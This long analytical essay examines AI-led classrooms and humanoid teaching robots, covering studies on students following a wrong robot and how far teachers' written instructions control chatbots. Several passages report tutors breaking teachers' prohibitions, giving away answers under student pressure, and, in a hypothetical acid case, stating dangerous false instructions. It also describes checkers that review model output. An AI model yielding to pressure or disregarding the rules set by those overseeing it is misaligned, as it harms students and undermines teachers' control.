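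Alpha says that its students learn at least twice as fast as others and that its classes score in the top 1 or 2% in the country. The figures come from MAP Growth, a test that many American schools use to track progress during the year. They have some value, but they can't show that the software caused the results. Most Alpha campuses charge $40,000 a year or more, and parents who pay that to try an unusual school differ from other parents in many ways that affect test scores.

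Learning "twice as fast" can also amount to a small difference in scores. In an invented example, a typical high-scoring student gains 3 points in a year and an Alpha student gains 6. The 3-point difference is about the size of the measurement error in one sitting of the test. Averaging over many students reduces that error, but it doesn't correct for any bias from how the school got its students.

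Regulators have had to judge the model on this evidence. In December 2024 Arizona's charter school board voted 4 to 3 to approve Unbound Academy, an online school with the same approach and some of the same people behind it. Pennsylvania's education department refused a similar application the following month. It called the AI teaching model "untested" and said the applicants had not shown how their tools would match the state's academic standards. Several other states have also rejected applications. Pennsylvania's second reason is more useful for accountability, because any new model is untested, but an applicant should be able to say who checks what the software teaches.

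Online charter schools also have a poor record. In 2015, researchers at Stanford compared their students with similar students in ordinary public schools and found that the online students had fallen behind by the equivalent of 180 days of learning in mathematics, a full school year. This is a good reason not to assume that a method that works in an expensive school with many adults present will also work on a laptop at home. It doesn't refute the Alpha model, because the study predates generative AI and the online schools used human teachers.

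In 2024, David Game College, a private school in London, began a GCSE class for about twenty students in which software led the academic work and "learning coaches" supported the students. It charged about £27,000 a year. Any results from the class would have the same problem as Alpha's figures, because families chose and paid for it, and they would come from far fewer students.

The better evidence comes from tutoring software in ordinary schools and colleges. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed many experiments and found that software that guides students through each step of a problem raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations over no tutoring, compared with 0.79 for human tutors. This supports the claim that software can explain things well, but the programs were mostly rule-based and supplemented teaching rather than replacing it. The California committee cites a Stanford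 review of AI in schools more generally, in which only 20 of more than 800 papers gave strong evidence about cause and effect.

All of these schools and experiments used screens, and much of the software worked with exercises that people had written or checked. None of them can show that a generative robot could safely lead a class by talking to the students.

### The argument from teacher shortages

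Many students do not have the good teacher that both sides tend to imagine. UNESCO estimated in 2024 that the world would need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030, about 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. For a student who has no physics teacher or is in a class of ninety, an AI tutor that is sometimes wrong could easily be an improvement.

In *AI teachers (AI-based robots as teachers)*, Malik and Shah use the teacher shortage to argue for robots, which factories can produce in large numbers and which do not get tired or moody. They also explain why the argument may fail where the shortage is worst, citing a price of about $13,500 for a humanoid teaching robot, before the costs of maintenance, training and a reliable power supply. If a teacher earns, say, $2,000 a year, that price would cover almost seven years of salary. A tutor on a cheap phone avoids most of this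 cost, so the shortage argument is much stronger for on-screen tutors than for robots.

A World Bank experiment in Nigeria gives some support to the idea that a machine may take the teacher's place. Secondary school students in Edo State used a chatbot in after-school sessions for six weeks, and afterwards scored about 0.3 standard deviations above a control group, enough to move an average student ahead of roughly 12% more of her classmates. However, the control group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours. Teachers also ran the sessions, chose the prompts and guided the students, so the result is encouraging for the use of AI where teachers are scarce, but is little evidence of how it would work where there are none.

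Accountability is hardest to arrange where there is no qualified teacher. As Matthias noted, people want the machine where they have no expert, so no expert can check it. An adult who keeps order can stop a student from touching acid only if she knows that the robot's advice is dangerous. If a government puts AI tutors in schools without qualified teachers, it seems fair that the government and the supplier, not the adult in the room, should answer for what the tutors say.

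The argument does not help Salamanca much, because Beehler defended Sally as a way to show students new technology and did not say that he couldn't find a robotics teacher. It is also not a reply to Ficek, who wanted the district to hire more people. Where people would take the job at a reasonable wage, a shortage is partly the result of decisions about pay, and buying robots may make it easier to put off raising it.

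Malik and Shah do not want robots to teach alone either. They propose four ways of sharing a class, from a robot that assists to one that teaches while a human sits at the back and steps in when something goes wrong. They would allow the last only once the technology has matured, and even then would keep the human there, because they fear that students taught by machines may become more like machines. They support this fear mainly with other writers' worries about phones and screens.

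### What would change minds

Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could find out. Charter schools that get too many applications usually have to choose students by lottery, and this creates something close to an experiment, since luck alone separates the winners from the losers. Researchers can estimate a school's effect on the students who attend because they won:

effect = (winners' average score − losers' average score) / (share of winners who attend − share of losers who attend)

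If half of the lottery winners enroll, no losers get in some other way, and the winners as a group later score 4 points higher than the losers, then the school raised its students' scores by about 8 points. An AI-led charter school could supply this evidence within a few years. If the gains disappeared when a lottery decided who attended, Alpha's supporters would have to give up their main claim. Regulators could no longer reasonably call the model untested if the gains held up among both rich and poor students.

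The teachers' union asked for independent evidence that the robot improves learning, so good test scores should count for something. They would not settle the matter, though, because the union's deeper claim is that teachers come to know their students by teaching them. A teacher who reads a muddled answer about the seasons may realise that the girl who wrote it hasn't slept. Alpha's supporters think that a guide with more time and no marking would notice sooner. Researchers could compare how often adults in the two kinds of school pick up bullying or distress, and ask students whether there is an adult they would tell. If guides did as well as teachers, the case for keeping instruction human would be much weaker. Abrams would probably not change her mind, because she objected to what the robot stood for in her community and made no prediction that a study could refute.

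Supporters of AI-led lessons should also want to know how often the adult in the room catches a mistake. Researchers could play recorded lessons containing a known number of false statements to both guides and subject teachers, and count how many each group noticed. If guides missed most of them, a school could keep its AI-led lessons but would need someone who knows the subject to listen in. That would remove much of the saving, and might not be possible in a country short of physics teachers.

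## What a robot's body and voice change

Two of the New York bills would bar a humanoid robot from tutoring but allow the same language model to tutor through an avatar on a laptop. That distinction makes sense only if the robot's body matters. England's product standards apply to any AI tutor, whatever it looks like.

A robot's body might matter for several reasons. A robot faces the student, nods and waits for an answer, much as a teacher would, and a child who is used to obeying adults in classrooms may obey it too. A student who hears it say that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer has only her memory to rely on, whereas on a screen she could scroll back, check her notes or show the sentence to her teacher. Several students may hear the same mistake at once. The robot's microphone, and its camera if it has one, can pick up students who never chose to talk to it. A child may also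 grow fond of a machine with a face and tell it things she would tell nobody else.

Suppliers could remove some of these differences fairly cheaply. Teachy Mini's developers put a laptop with a live transcript next to the robot, and any classroom robot could have a similar display. A loudspeaker even has an advantage over a laptop with headphones, because a teacher two benches away may overhear it. Cameras and microphones are also found on other devices. Johnston, in *Privacy considerations of using social robots in education* (2023), found that privacy was the main concern at roundtables with 105 people in four regions, but she counted chatbots as social robots. A robot's apparent authority and students' attachment to it are harder to remove through design.

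### Students who follow a robot that is wrong

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested 40 Swedish high-school students with an average age of nearly 18. Each sat alone with Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, and judged eight statements about electric circuits true or false. The students had covered the theory in class. The student gave a first answer, the robot gave its own with four arguments for it, and the student gave a final answer. The robot was wrong about two of the easiest statements.

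Of the 80 answers students gave to those two questions, 45 were right before they heard the robot's arguments and 11 were right afterwards. In 34 cases a student gave up a correct answer for the robot's wrong one, and everyone who started out wrong stayed wrong. Only one student resisted the robot on both questions. Stronger students gave way as readily as weaker ones. Students who used chatbots more were more likely to follow the robot's mistakes, which gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with AI will teach students to question it.

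The researchers also varied how sure the robot seemed. Students went along with it in 94% of cases when it spoke quickly, nodded and looked straight at them, and in 71% when it paused, tilted its head and hedged. The researchers varied its manner only on questions where it was right, so the experiment does not show whether a hesitant robot would mislead fewer students. But the results suggest that a supplier should check the robot's voice and face as well as its words, since a speech synthesiser could read out a doubtful answer about acid in a brisk, confident tone.

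This robot was scripted, and some students may have gone along with it without being convinced. More importantly, no group read the same four plausible arguments on a screen, where they might have been just as persuasive. So the experiment is good evidence that schools can't rely on students to catch a robot's mistakes, but it doesn't show that students missed them because of the robot's body.

According to *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children stop trusting a screen-based chatbot that is too confident when it is wrong. That need not conflict with the Swedish result, because the students there got no feedback on their answers and had no easy way to discover that the robot had misled them. The girl in the seasons case would not find out until she got her test back.

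### What younger children believe, copy and confide

Most of the experiments on younger children predate generative robots. *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024) used data from 2017 and 2018 on 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. A robot or an adult named familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, then named new ones, and the researchers checked whether the child accepted the new names. Children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult, but the younger ones trusted an inaccurate adult more than an inaccurate robot.

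In another study from 2024, Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed videos of a robot and a person to 111 children aged 3 to 6. The children preferred whichever had been right before, and leaned towards the robot when both had been right. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* cautions that videos may not capture how children behave with a real robot, and that the robot's novelty may have swayed them. *Shall I Trust You?* (2020) used a trust game with children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9. The three-year-olds trusted the human more easily at first, while the seven-year-olds generally trusted the robot more.

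Small children therefore seem able to lower their trust in a robot that makes mistakes. But in the naming experiments, they already knew the names of the familiar objects. A student normally asks a tutor about something she doesn't know, so she is much less likely to notice its mistakes.

Children may also copy a robot even when they can see the right answer. In a 2018 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, 43 children aged 7 to 9 compared the lengths of lines. Alone, they got 87% right. When three small robots gave the same wrong answers aloud, the children's score fell to 75%, and about three quarters of their mistakes matched what the robots had said. Adults did not go along with the robots. A classroom would usually have only one robot, so the pressure might be weaker.

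This matters when several students listen together. Suppose each of five students has a 20% chance of noticing a false statement. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they take their cue from the robot or from one another, the chance could be much closer to the 20% for a student alone.

There is some evidence that children would confide in a robot. In a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot that researchers secretly controlled. Most thought it could be a friend and that they could trust it with secrets, though the fifteen-year-olds were less inclined to think so. In 2022, Cambridge researchers had a small robot ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their wellbeing, and some told it things they had not put in a questionnaire.

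The girl in the distress case might tell a robot what she had told no adult, but that would help her only if the robot responded well and an adult found out. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how a generative toy that misreads a child's feelings may leave the child without comfort from either the toy or an adult. The research concerned much younger children, but the same could happen to a fifteen-year-old.

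### The robot against the screen

Direct comparisons give mixed results. The review *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites an experiment in which children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for its on-screen counterpart, and another in which a personalised robot tutor produced larger learning gains than a virtual or voice-only one. It also cites a study that found almost no effect on children, except that they enjoyed a physical robot more when it gestured. Tisza and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which primary-school children learned foreign words equally well from a robot and a tablet.

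None of those results concerns false or dangerous advice, though a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues comes a little closer. Adults were more willing to throw a pile of textbooks in the bin when the robot asking them was in the room than when it appeared on live video. This suggests that a robot's presence can make people more obedient, although a student would have more reason to hesitate before following dangerous instructions about acid than before throwing away books.

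There is less evidence on bodies combined with language models. Tisza and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that compared a robot with text and voice agents that also used language models. People might prefer the robot for feeling connected and for talking through a choice, but it could also make them anxious. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) found that average trust was lower when an AI supporter had a virtual human body (7.05 out of 10) than when it was only a voice (7.5). The difference is small, and the body was a figure on a screen, not a physical robot.

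A robot's body can make students less dependent on what an AI tells them. In *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026), students wrote simple programs with help from a conversational AI, and some could watch a robot carry out their code. These students used the robot's movements to test their ideas, while the others relied more on the AI's confirmation and sometimes left errors uncorrected. But this robot let students check the AI's advice, whereas a robot tutor gives the advice itself.

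### Pepper and Teachy Mini

*A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (Sievers, 2025) describes three visits to a ninth-grade biology class in Germany with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. The robot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with the teacher's material in its instructions. Groups of four or five students spent about ten minutes with it in a separate room while the teacher stayed with the rest of the class. Sievers acknowledges that the robot could go beyond the material, generally without a teacher's supervision.

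The main problem was hearing. Pepper often misunderstood students or caught only part of what they said, and it treated their pauses for thought as the end of a sentence. Short answers worked best, so a true-or-false quiz went well.

On the third visit, 18 students aged 14 to 17 filled in a questionnaire. Half said the robot had conveyed the material appropriately, and the other half said it partly had. Sixteen found it a useful addition to lessons, and two found it partly useful. One student said it sometimes explained things better than the teacher, and another complained of "too much information at the same time". Some students asked why they shouldn't just use their phones, which would be quicker.

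They rated its competence at around 24 out of 30 despite frequent breakdowns. Sievers suspects that its subject knowledge outweighed its poor hearing in the ratings. That is a little worrying, because students can tell when a robot has misheard them much more easily than when it has misstated a fact. He did not report how many of its statements were false or test what the students had learned, so it is hard to know whether the robot deserved the rating.

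The Teachy Mini experiment checked a sample of conversations for false statements, but it took place outside a classroom. Vonschallen and colleagues recruited 24 adults aged 23 to 36, half of them current students and half recent graduates. Each worked with either the prepared or the unprepared robot, with no supervisor in the room.

Participants rated the prepared robot 5.5 out of 7 for behaving responsibly and the unprepared one 4.5. But they rated the two almost equally on usefulness, ease of use and willingness to use them again, even though the unprepared robot made all ten of the false statements the researchers found. The group that used the unprepared robot also felt slightly more competent afterwards, although its average test score had not improved. With so few participants, these results could easily be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to treat students' satisfaction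 as evidence that a robot is accurate.

Neither trial compared the robot with the same model on a screen. Sievers had no comparison group, and both groups in Vonschallen and colleagues' trial used a robot.

### Whom people blame for a robot's mistake

People may also blame a robot in a way they would not blame a website. In another 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, a humanoid robot wrongly denied 40 undergraduates a $20 prize. About 65% held the robot at least partly accountable. They considered it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

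*Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises several similar experiments. In one, participants blamed a robot presented as autonomous almost as much as they blamed a human, but they blamed a robot presented as not autonomous only about as much as they blamed the surroundings. In another, participants did the opposite and assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

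The way a robot presents itself also affects whom people blame for its mistakes. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a robot appeared to 12 people as one character, and all 12 blamed that character. When it appeared as two characters, how people divided the blame between them depended on how the characters shared the body. Some people blame themselves instead. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) describes participants who apologised and doubted their own instructions after a supposed robot made deliberate errors.

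These experiments involved everyday tasks and small groups, and a ten-year-old may assign blame differently from an undergraduate. But they point to a problem for accountability, because a robot can't compensate a burned boy or explain to his parents why nobody tested it. Stedtler and Leventi report that people prefer robots that take the blame for mistakes. If the robot in the acid case apologized, people might pay less attention to the company that sold it and the school that put it on the bench. A boy who thought he had asked the question badly might not complain.

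### Why England discourages names and characters

The Department for Education wants suppliers to avoid products that imply they have emotions, consciousness, personhood, agency or identity. An AI tutor should not have a name, avatar or character that gives that impression. It should describe its function instead of saying "I think", and it should not try to build a personal relationship or draw out personal disclosures. The department says it is concerned about harm to students' emotional and social development, including emotional dependence. Davies says many of the January 2026 additions reflect what students said in a consultation.

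Human-like design may also affect what children believe. *The Psychologist* reports earlier research suggesting that evidence of accuracy alone is not enough for young children to trust a robot, and that signs of a mind matter too. In *The Minds That Matter*, children aged about seven and a half and older preferred a robot with a mind to one with feelings for factual questions, but had no such preference for social ones. A robot that seems to think might therefore be more convincing when it is wrong, whether or not the child is fond of it.

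Banning "I think" takes away one way for a robot to express doubt. The Swedish researchers used that phrase to make their robot sound unsure, and students followed the unsure robot less often. A supplier that drops the phrase needs a substitute, such as "This answer may be wrong".

Sally, the robot that Salamanca agreed to buy, has a woman's name and a human face, so it would fit these standards badly. The department allows characters in short role-plays with a clear teaching purpose if the supplier frames them clearly and sets visual limits. Altus Schools' robot might qualify while playing Nikola Tesla for one history lesson, but probably not as Remi the wellness coach. A humanoid robot also keeps its face after the role-play ends, whereas an on-screen character can be removed.

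A robot would not meet the standards just by telling students that they are talking to a machine. Teachy Mini had to identify itself as an AI, but it also had a name, acted as a "study buddy", asked about hobbies and told a learner "I'm glad I could help you!" The standards did not apply to it because it was a prototype for adults outside England, but a supplier could not simply copy its manner for English schools.

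The standards are only guidance, so they do not make a named humanoid illegal. A plain, unnamed robot that spoke in functional language could meet this part of the standards, even though New York's S10671 might count it as a humanoid because of its voice.

### Whether robots need rules of their own

Researchers in the field want rules, though not necessarily separate ones. Tisza and colleagues surveyed 16 experts between November 2023 and April 2024 in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously and then rank the group's suggestions. The experts ranked the lack of legal and ethical standards as the most important challenge. Of ten possible roles for robots, they ranked assisting a teacher as the most important and taking over teachers' work entirely as the least. They rated the likelihood of such a takeover within five years at 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 6.

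Tisza and colleagues call the agreement on these rankings "substantial", but their own figures suggest otherwise. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall values were 0.04 for opportunities, 0.02 for challenges and 0.14 for roles, which most statisticians would call slight agreement. The experts agreed far more about the takeover of teachers' work, with a kappa of about 0.6. The organisers drew the experts from their professional network and did not set out to include schoolteachers or parents.

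Tisza and colleagues found that nearly all the challenges the experts listed would apply to AI in education generally. They add that robots can produce different emotional responses and attachments from screens, but robots and laptops raise much the same problems with regulation, safety, cost and training.

The evidence seems strong enough to justify a few modest precautions, such as displaying a robot's words as text and not leaving children alone with it for long. It is too weak to show that a robot's false answer misleads more students than the same answer on a screen, so it doesn't justify banning robots but allowing screens to prevent misinformation. There is somewhat better evidence for a ban to prevent attachment, though much of it comes from short meetings with robots that were new to the children.

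A fairly simple experiment could settle the first question. Researchers would assign students at random to a robot, a plain loudspeaker with the same voice, or text on a screen. All three groups would get identical answers, including a few planted mistakes that the researchers corrected before anyone left. In the Swedish experiment, students gave way in 76% of their disagreements with a wrong robot. Suppose the figure for text were 66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the number of students needed in each group would be about

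*n* ≈ 7.84 × [0.76 × 0.24 + 0.66 × 0.34] / (0.76 − 0.66)² ≈ 320

if each student contributed one disagreement. That is eight times as many students per group as took part in the whole Swedish study, but a large school district could manage it. Attachment would need a longer trial, lasting at least a term, in which researchers recorded what students confided and whether they also told an adult.

If students followed the robot more often than the loudspeaker, legislators would have a good reason to regulate robots' bodies. If they followed both equally, but more often than the text, the rules should cover any AI tutor that speaks, including one on a phone.

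## How far a teacher's instructions control the robot

A teacher controls a robot, whatever it looks like, mostly through the instructions she writes before the lesson. If those instructions reliably determined what it did, the complaint that she is blamed for a machine she barely controls would be much weaker. The instructors interviewed for *Bespoke Bots* (2026) differed on many features of a classroom chatbot, but largely agreed that they wanted to set its limits, teaching strategies and course materials.

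Nearly all the evidence on whether such instructions work comes from on-screen tutors. It probably carries over to robots, because the instructions reach the language model as text either way. But a robot can mishear the student, so a teacher probably has somewhat less control over it.

### How the instructions reach the model

*Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical tool. The teacher types what the chatbot is for into a box marked Purpose, and how it should behave into a box marked Rules. She can also describe its character and tone, choose among six language models, and set four sliders, including confidence and formality, to low, medium or high. The software copies her purpose and rules word for word and replaces each slider setting with a ready-made sentence. It puts all this before the conversation so far and the student's latest question,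 and the model works from the whole text.

Uploaded files reach the model differently, through retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts them into pieces of 1,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 200, and turns every piece into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It does the same with the student's question and looks for the pieces with the most similar numbers. The model receives only those pieces, and only when file search is on. If a student asks "which one goes in first?" without mentioning acid, the search may return the wrong passage from a laboratory safety sheet, even though the teacher who uploaded it may assume that the robot knows it.

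A written instruction makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it cannot block a reply outright, as a line of code can. Vague instructions guide the robot's replies badly. Some of the teachers, for example, asked for step-by-step guidance, which could mean leading a student through a problem one step at a time or writing out every step for her.

The model's training can also conflict with a teacher's instructions. Developers train models to be helpful, and for most users that means giving the answer. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course and found that more than 95% explained the material or solved the problem. Some designs also put the answer in the text given to the model. In *LLteacher*, Furfaro and Mosciatti (2025) give a statistics tutor the instructor's solution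 and tell the tutor never to reveal it. They illustrate this with sample conversations, which can't show how often the tutor follows the instruction.

### Twenty-seven teachers with an hour to practise

Riahi and colleagues tested their tool in summer 2026 at workshops for 27 middle-school teachers, mostly of science, from two US states. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to explore the tool, build a chatbot and try it by typing what a student might ask. They then discussed it in focus groups.

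The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 4 on whether it answered the previous message and whether it served the purpose, followed the rules and kept to the persona (character and tone) in the teacher's configuration. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the scoring. On a sample of 58 exchanges, its scores matched the researchers' exactly 77% of the time, and 83% after they clarified its instructions. The second figure may be a little high, because they used the same 58 exchanges to revise the instructions and to test them. The researchers then combined each chatbot's scores and counted a 3 or 4 as a pass.

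| What the replies had to match | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 | Share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's message (responsiveness) | 24 | 88.9% | 3.67 |
| The persona | 22 | 81.5% | 3.48 |
| The teacher's rules | 19 | 70.4% | 3.26 |
| The teacher's purpose | 16 | 59.3% | 3.00 |

Eight teachers had a chatbot that did not follow their rules, and eleven had one that did not serve its purpose, even though most of the chatbots sounded right and answered the question. A teacher who judges a tutor by how it sounds could easily miss these failures.

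The purpose scores may be too low, because a reply earned full marks only if it served the whole stated purpose, and a chatbot meant to help students plan an experiment can hardly do that in one reply. The rules scores may be too high, because a reply that followed most but not all of the rules still earned a 3, so a chatbot could pass while breaking the one rule that mattered for safety. With only 27 chatbots in the sample, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 84% for rules and from 41% to 75% for purpose, so the study doesn't establish that rules work better than purposes.

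Some of the trouble began with the teachers. At least seven wrote no limits on the chatbot's behaviour in either box, and one admitted not understanding the sliders. But another teacher told the chatbot not to give the answer and found that "one model gave the answer and the other didn't". A teacher's rule may therefore stop working if a supplier changes the model inside a robot, even if the teacher hasn't changed the rule.

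The main limit of the study is that teachers played the students. One teacher asked a chatbot about the water cycle one question on the topic, which it answered, and one off the topic, which it declined. That is a reasonable first test, but a bored thirteen-year-old would try harder to get it off the topic. The teachers were also new to the tool and might have written better instructions after a month with it. The study could therefore overstate or understate how well teachers' instructions control the chatbot in an ordinary classroom.

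### What happened with real users

*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* describes a setting closer to a classroom. In spring 2025, 16 teachers in Washington state used a screen-based tutor with 878 middle- and high-school students, who had 1,479 typed conversations with it. The teachers' instructions were added to general ones that education researchers had written for the product.

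The teacher's instructions kept students on the subject, with about 71% of conversations staying fully on task and fewer than 1% straying badly. The instructions were less effective at making students think, and in 38% of conversations the student did not reach the depth of reasoning the teacher had aimed for. This rose to 46% when the teacher had aimed for strategic thinking. The shortfall was smaller when the teacher had specified where the task should end, for instance after two points backed by evidence.

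A teacher's rule against direct answers clearly made the tutor less likely to give a final answer, which it did in 7.7% of conversations with such a rule and 16.2% of those without one. The tutor was more likely to give the answer when a student asked for it outright, doing so in 26.1% of those conversations and 12.5% of the others. According to *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, many of these answers came only after long attempts to help, so some may have been good teaching.

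The teachers volunteered and chose their own rules, so those who banned direct answers may have differed from the others in other ways. Two of the six researchers worked for the company that made the product. The product ran on models such as GPT-4o, and newer models may follow instructions more closely.

However, newer models have not solved the problem. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations from February 2025 to July 2026 between adults, mostly students, and 35 screen-based chatbots that educators had set up, mainly for college courses. In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the educator had required. It did something the educator had expressly forbidden in 16.6% and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. An educator who checked only the facts would have missed the most common failures. Here too, a language model did most of the scoring. Five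 chatbots accounted for more than half the conversations, so a few badly written configurations may have had a large effect on the results.

The length of a conversation matters too. These chatbots gave about six replies per conversation on average. Suppose each reply carries the same independent risk *q* of breaking a prohibition. Then

1 − (1 − *q*)⁶ = 0.166, which gives *q* ≈ 3%

and over thirty replies the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Real breaches probably cluster in certain chatbots and conversations, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests why a rule can survive a quick trial and then fail during a lesson. When Liu and colleagues looked at how educators used their own chatbots, the median conversation lasted 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the people the chatbots were meant for.

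They also tried to fix these failures by leaving each educator's instructions unchanged and adding a list of what the educator expected of the student, a short introduction and six general instructions, such as to ask one question at a time. They then paid 200 college students to play the intended users of ten of the chatbots. Breaches of prohibitions fell from 12.1% to 5.0% of conversations, and incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%, and the chatbots gave away full solutions too early slightly more often than before. A supplier could apparently still make a teacher's instructions work much better without changing them. It is hard to blame the teacher for failures that the supplier could have prevented in this way.

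### A rule that gets a boy burned

Suppose the chemistry teacher in the acid case has told the robot never to give students the answer, but to help them work it out with questions. She wrote this rule for homework, where it makes sense. During the practical, the boy asks which liquid to pour in first and tells the robot to hurry because everyone else has finished.

The robot might follow the teacher's rule exactly and ask the student what he remembers about mixing acids with water. He remembers nothing useful, guesses, and pours the water into the acid. This is partly the teacher's failure, because she used a homework rule at a laboratory bench and made no exception for danger. But the supplier could have built in a safety rule that overrode hers, and the school may not have given her time to test the robot.

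Or the robot might give in to the student and tell him to pour the water into the acid, which is wrong and also breaks the teacher's rule. If it had followed her instructions, he would not have heard the false answer. The supplier is mainly accountable for this failure, unless the teacher had already seen the robot give in to pressure and used it anyway.

A good reply would also have broken her rule. The robot should have told him to stop, said that the acid goes slowly into the water, and sent him to fetch the teacher. Under Riahi and colleagues' scoring, that reply would probably have lost marks for breaking the rule. But in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it would have tracked her reasons. So a supplier can't clear itself of blame just by showing that the robot followed the teacher's typed instructions.

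### A checker between the model and the student

Some researchers would check the model's answers before students get them, rather than rely on the model to follow instructions. In *Framing the Machine* (Technology and Society, 2026), Savvas Chatzichristofis, a professor of artificial intelligence in Cyprus, proposes that schools run their own software between the commercial model and the student. Curriculum authorities, school boards and parent councils would set the software's defaults and review its logs. A teacher would see each answer before the student did and could rewrite it.

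This would satisfy Oklahoma's review rule even if the rule is read literally. It would also end conversation with the robot, since a student would have to wait for the teacher to reach her question. Chatzichristofis considers the delay an advantage because the teacher can get students thinking before the answer appears. That is plausible when a class is studying one passage of *Macbeth*, but not when a student is in the middle of a lab experiment and needs an answer right away.

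*Designing an AI-Supported Framework for Literary Text Adaptation in Primary Classrooms* (Chatzichristofis, Tsopozidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing version of the checker, in a system that adapts literature for children aged 7 to 12. A language model, which may be the same one that wrote the text, assesses whether the text suits the age group, avoids cultural bias, stays faithful to the original and handles charged claims with care. The teacher can accept, edit or override its suggestions. None of the four checks covers whether statements about the world are true. Eight primary educators tried the system and found it easy to use, but ease of use doesn't show how many bad answers it catches. Chatzichristofis also mentions pilots in which children aged 10 to 12 began to ask why the AI had said something instead of copying it. This is encouraging, but the teaching may have contributed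 more to it than the checker did.

An automatic checker would be quick enough for live use. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes one in a screen-based tutor for two university programming courses. Ordinary code sets a limit on how much help the tutor can give, on an eight-step scale from encouragement to a full solution. This code never reads the student's message, so students cannot change the limit by arguing. A separate detector removes program code that would reveal the solution. On risky turns, a second model compares the draft with the limit and can send it back for rewriting.

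Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students, not real ones, and it met all four of his targets. These included staying within the permitted level of help on at least 95% of turns under pressure and holding back honest help on no more than 5%. A robot would lose one of the main protections because it speaks in plain prose, and the detector recognises program code but is known to miss solutions in prose.

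### Choosing what the robot knows

In their interview study, Vonschallen and colleagues argue instead that developers can't fully control what a generative robot does, but can choose what information it has. They propose giving it information about its role and limits, the student's goals and progress, and the course materials, timetable and teaching methods. The supplier could put stable facts in the hidden instructions and update the rest as the student learns. A second language model could coordinate this, for instance by making the robot gentler with a student under stress.

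This idea is based on interviews with six students and six lecturers at Swiss and German universities, and the researchers say that nobody has implemented or tested the full set of requirements. The Teachy Mini trial gives the idea a little support, at least for plain mistakes like the one about the seasons. Knowledge would help less in the acid case, where a robot might have the correct procedure in its materials and still withhold it because of the teacher's rule.

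The proposal might also reduce the teacher's control. Several participants wanted the robot's role to be adjustable, and one lecturer thought students should choose it themselves. All six students thought the robot should mainly serve students rather than lecturers, and five did not want lecturers to use it to set compulsory tasks. A teacher can hardly be held accountable for settings that a student has chosen. Some participants also wanted the robot to recognise stress and low motivation, but the EU ban on inferring emotions in schools would probably rule this out if the robot relied on a student's face or voice.

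### Testing before the first lesson

A convincing test would begin with a list of what the robot must do, what it must never do, and which dangers override everything else. The testers should agree on the list and the pass marks before they see any results. They should ask each question many times, because the same words can produce different replies, and keep some conversations going for as long as a lesson. Their imaginary students should include one who is really stuck, one who keeps demanding the answer, one who claims that a teacher has given permission, and one in distress. The testers should play the questions aloud to the robot in children's voices, over classroom noise.

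The pass marks should depend on how much harm a breach could cause. Giving away one homework answer in twenty may be tolerable, but giving the wrong order for mixing acid and water that often is not. By the earlier formula, 300 conversations under pressure without a breach would show only that breaches probably occur in fewer than about 1 in 100 such conversations.

Language models can play the students cheaply, but they tend to know too much. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an AI examiner that gave the expected grade to each of five simulated students. The topic had to be fictional so that the weak students would not show knowledge they were supposed to lack. A simulated twelve-year-old who already knows about the tilt of the Earth's axis is a poor test of the seasons lesson. Teachers can correct for this, and simulations can also help teachers. In *A Piece of Theatre*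 (2024), a teacher tested a chatbot about cyberbullying by playing a student, and the software suggested remarks from simulated students to challenge the teacher's assumptions.

The supplier can run the large tests most cheaply, but it has an interest in passing, so somebody else should check. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) recommends that regulators set up central, independent reviews, partly because educators say vetting these tools adds to their workload. But an independent reviewer can't test the rules one teacher writes for one class. To test them, the teacher needs an hour with the robot, her rules and the questions her students tend to ask, and the school has to give her that hour. If she had the time and didn't use it, she would share the blame for a rule that failed at the first attempt, but it would be unfair to blame her for one that failed only at the two-hundredth.

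## Whether a teacher can keep watch over what the robot says

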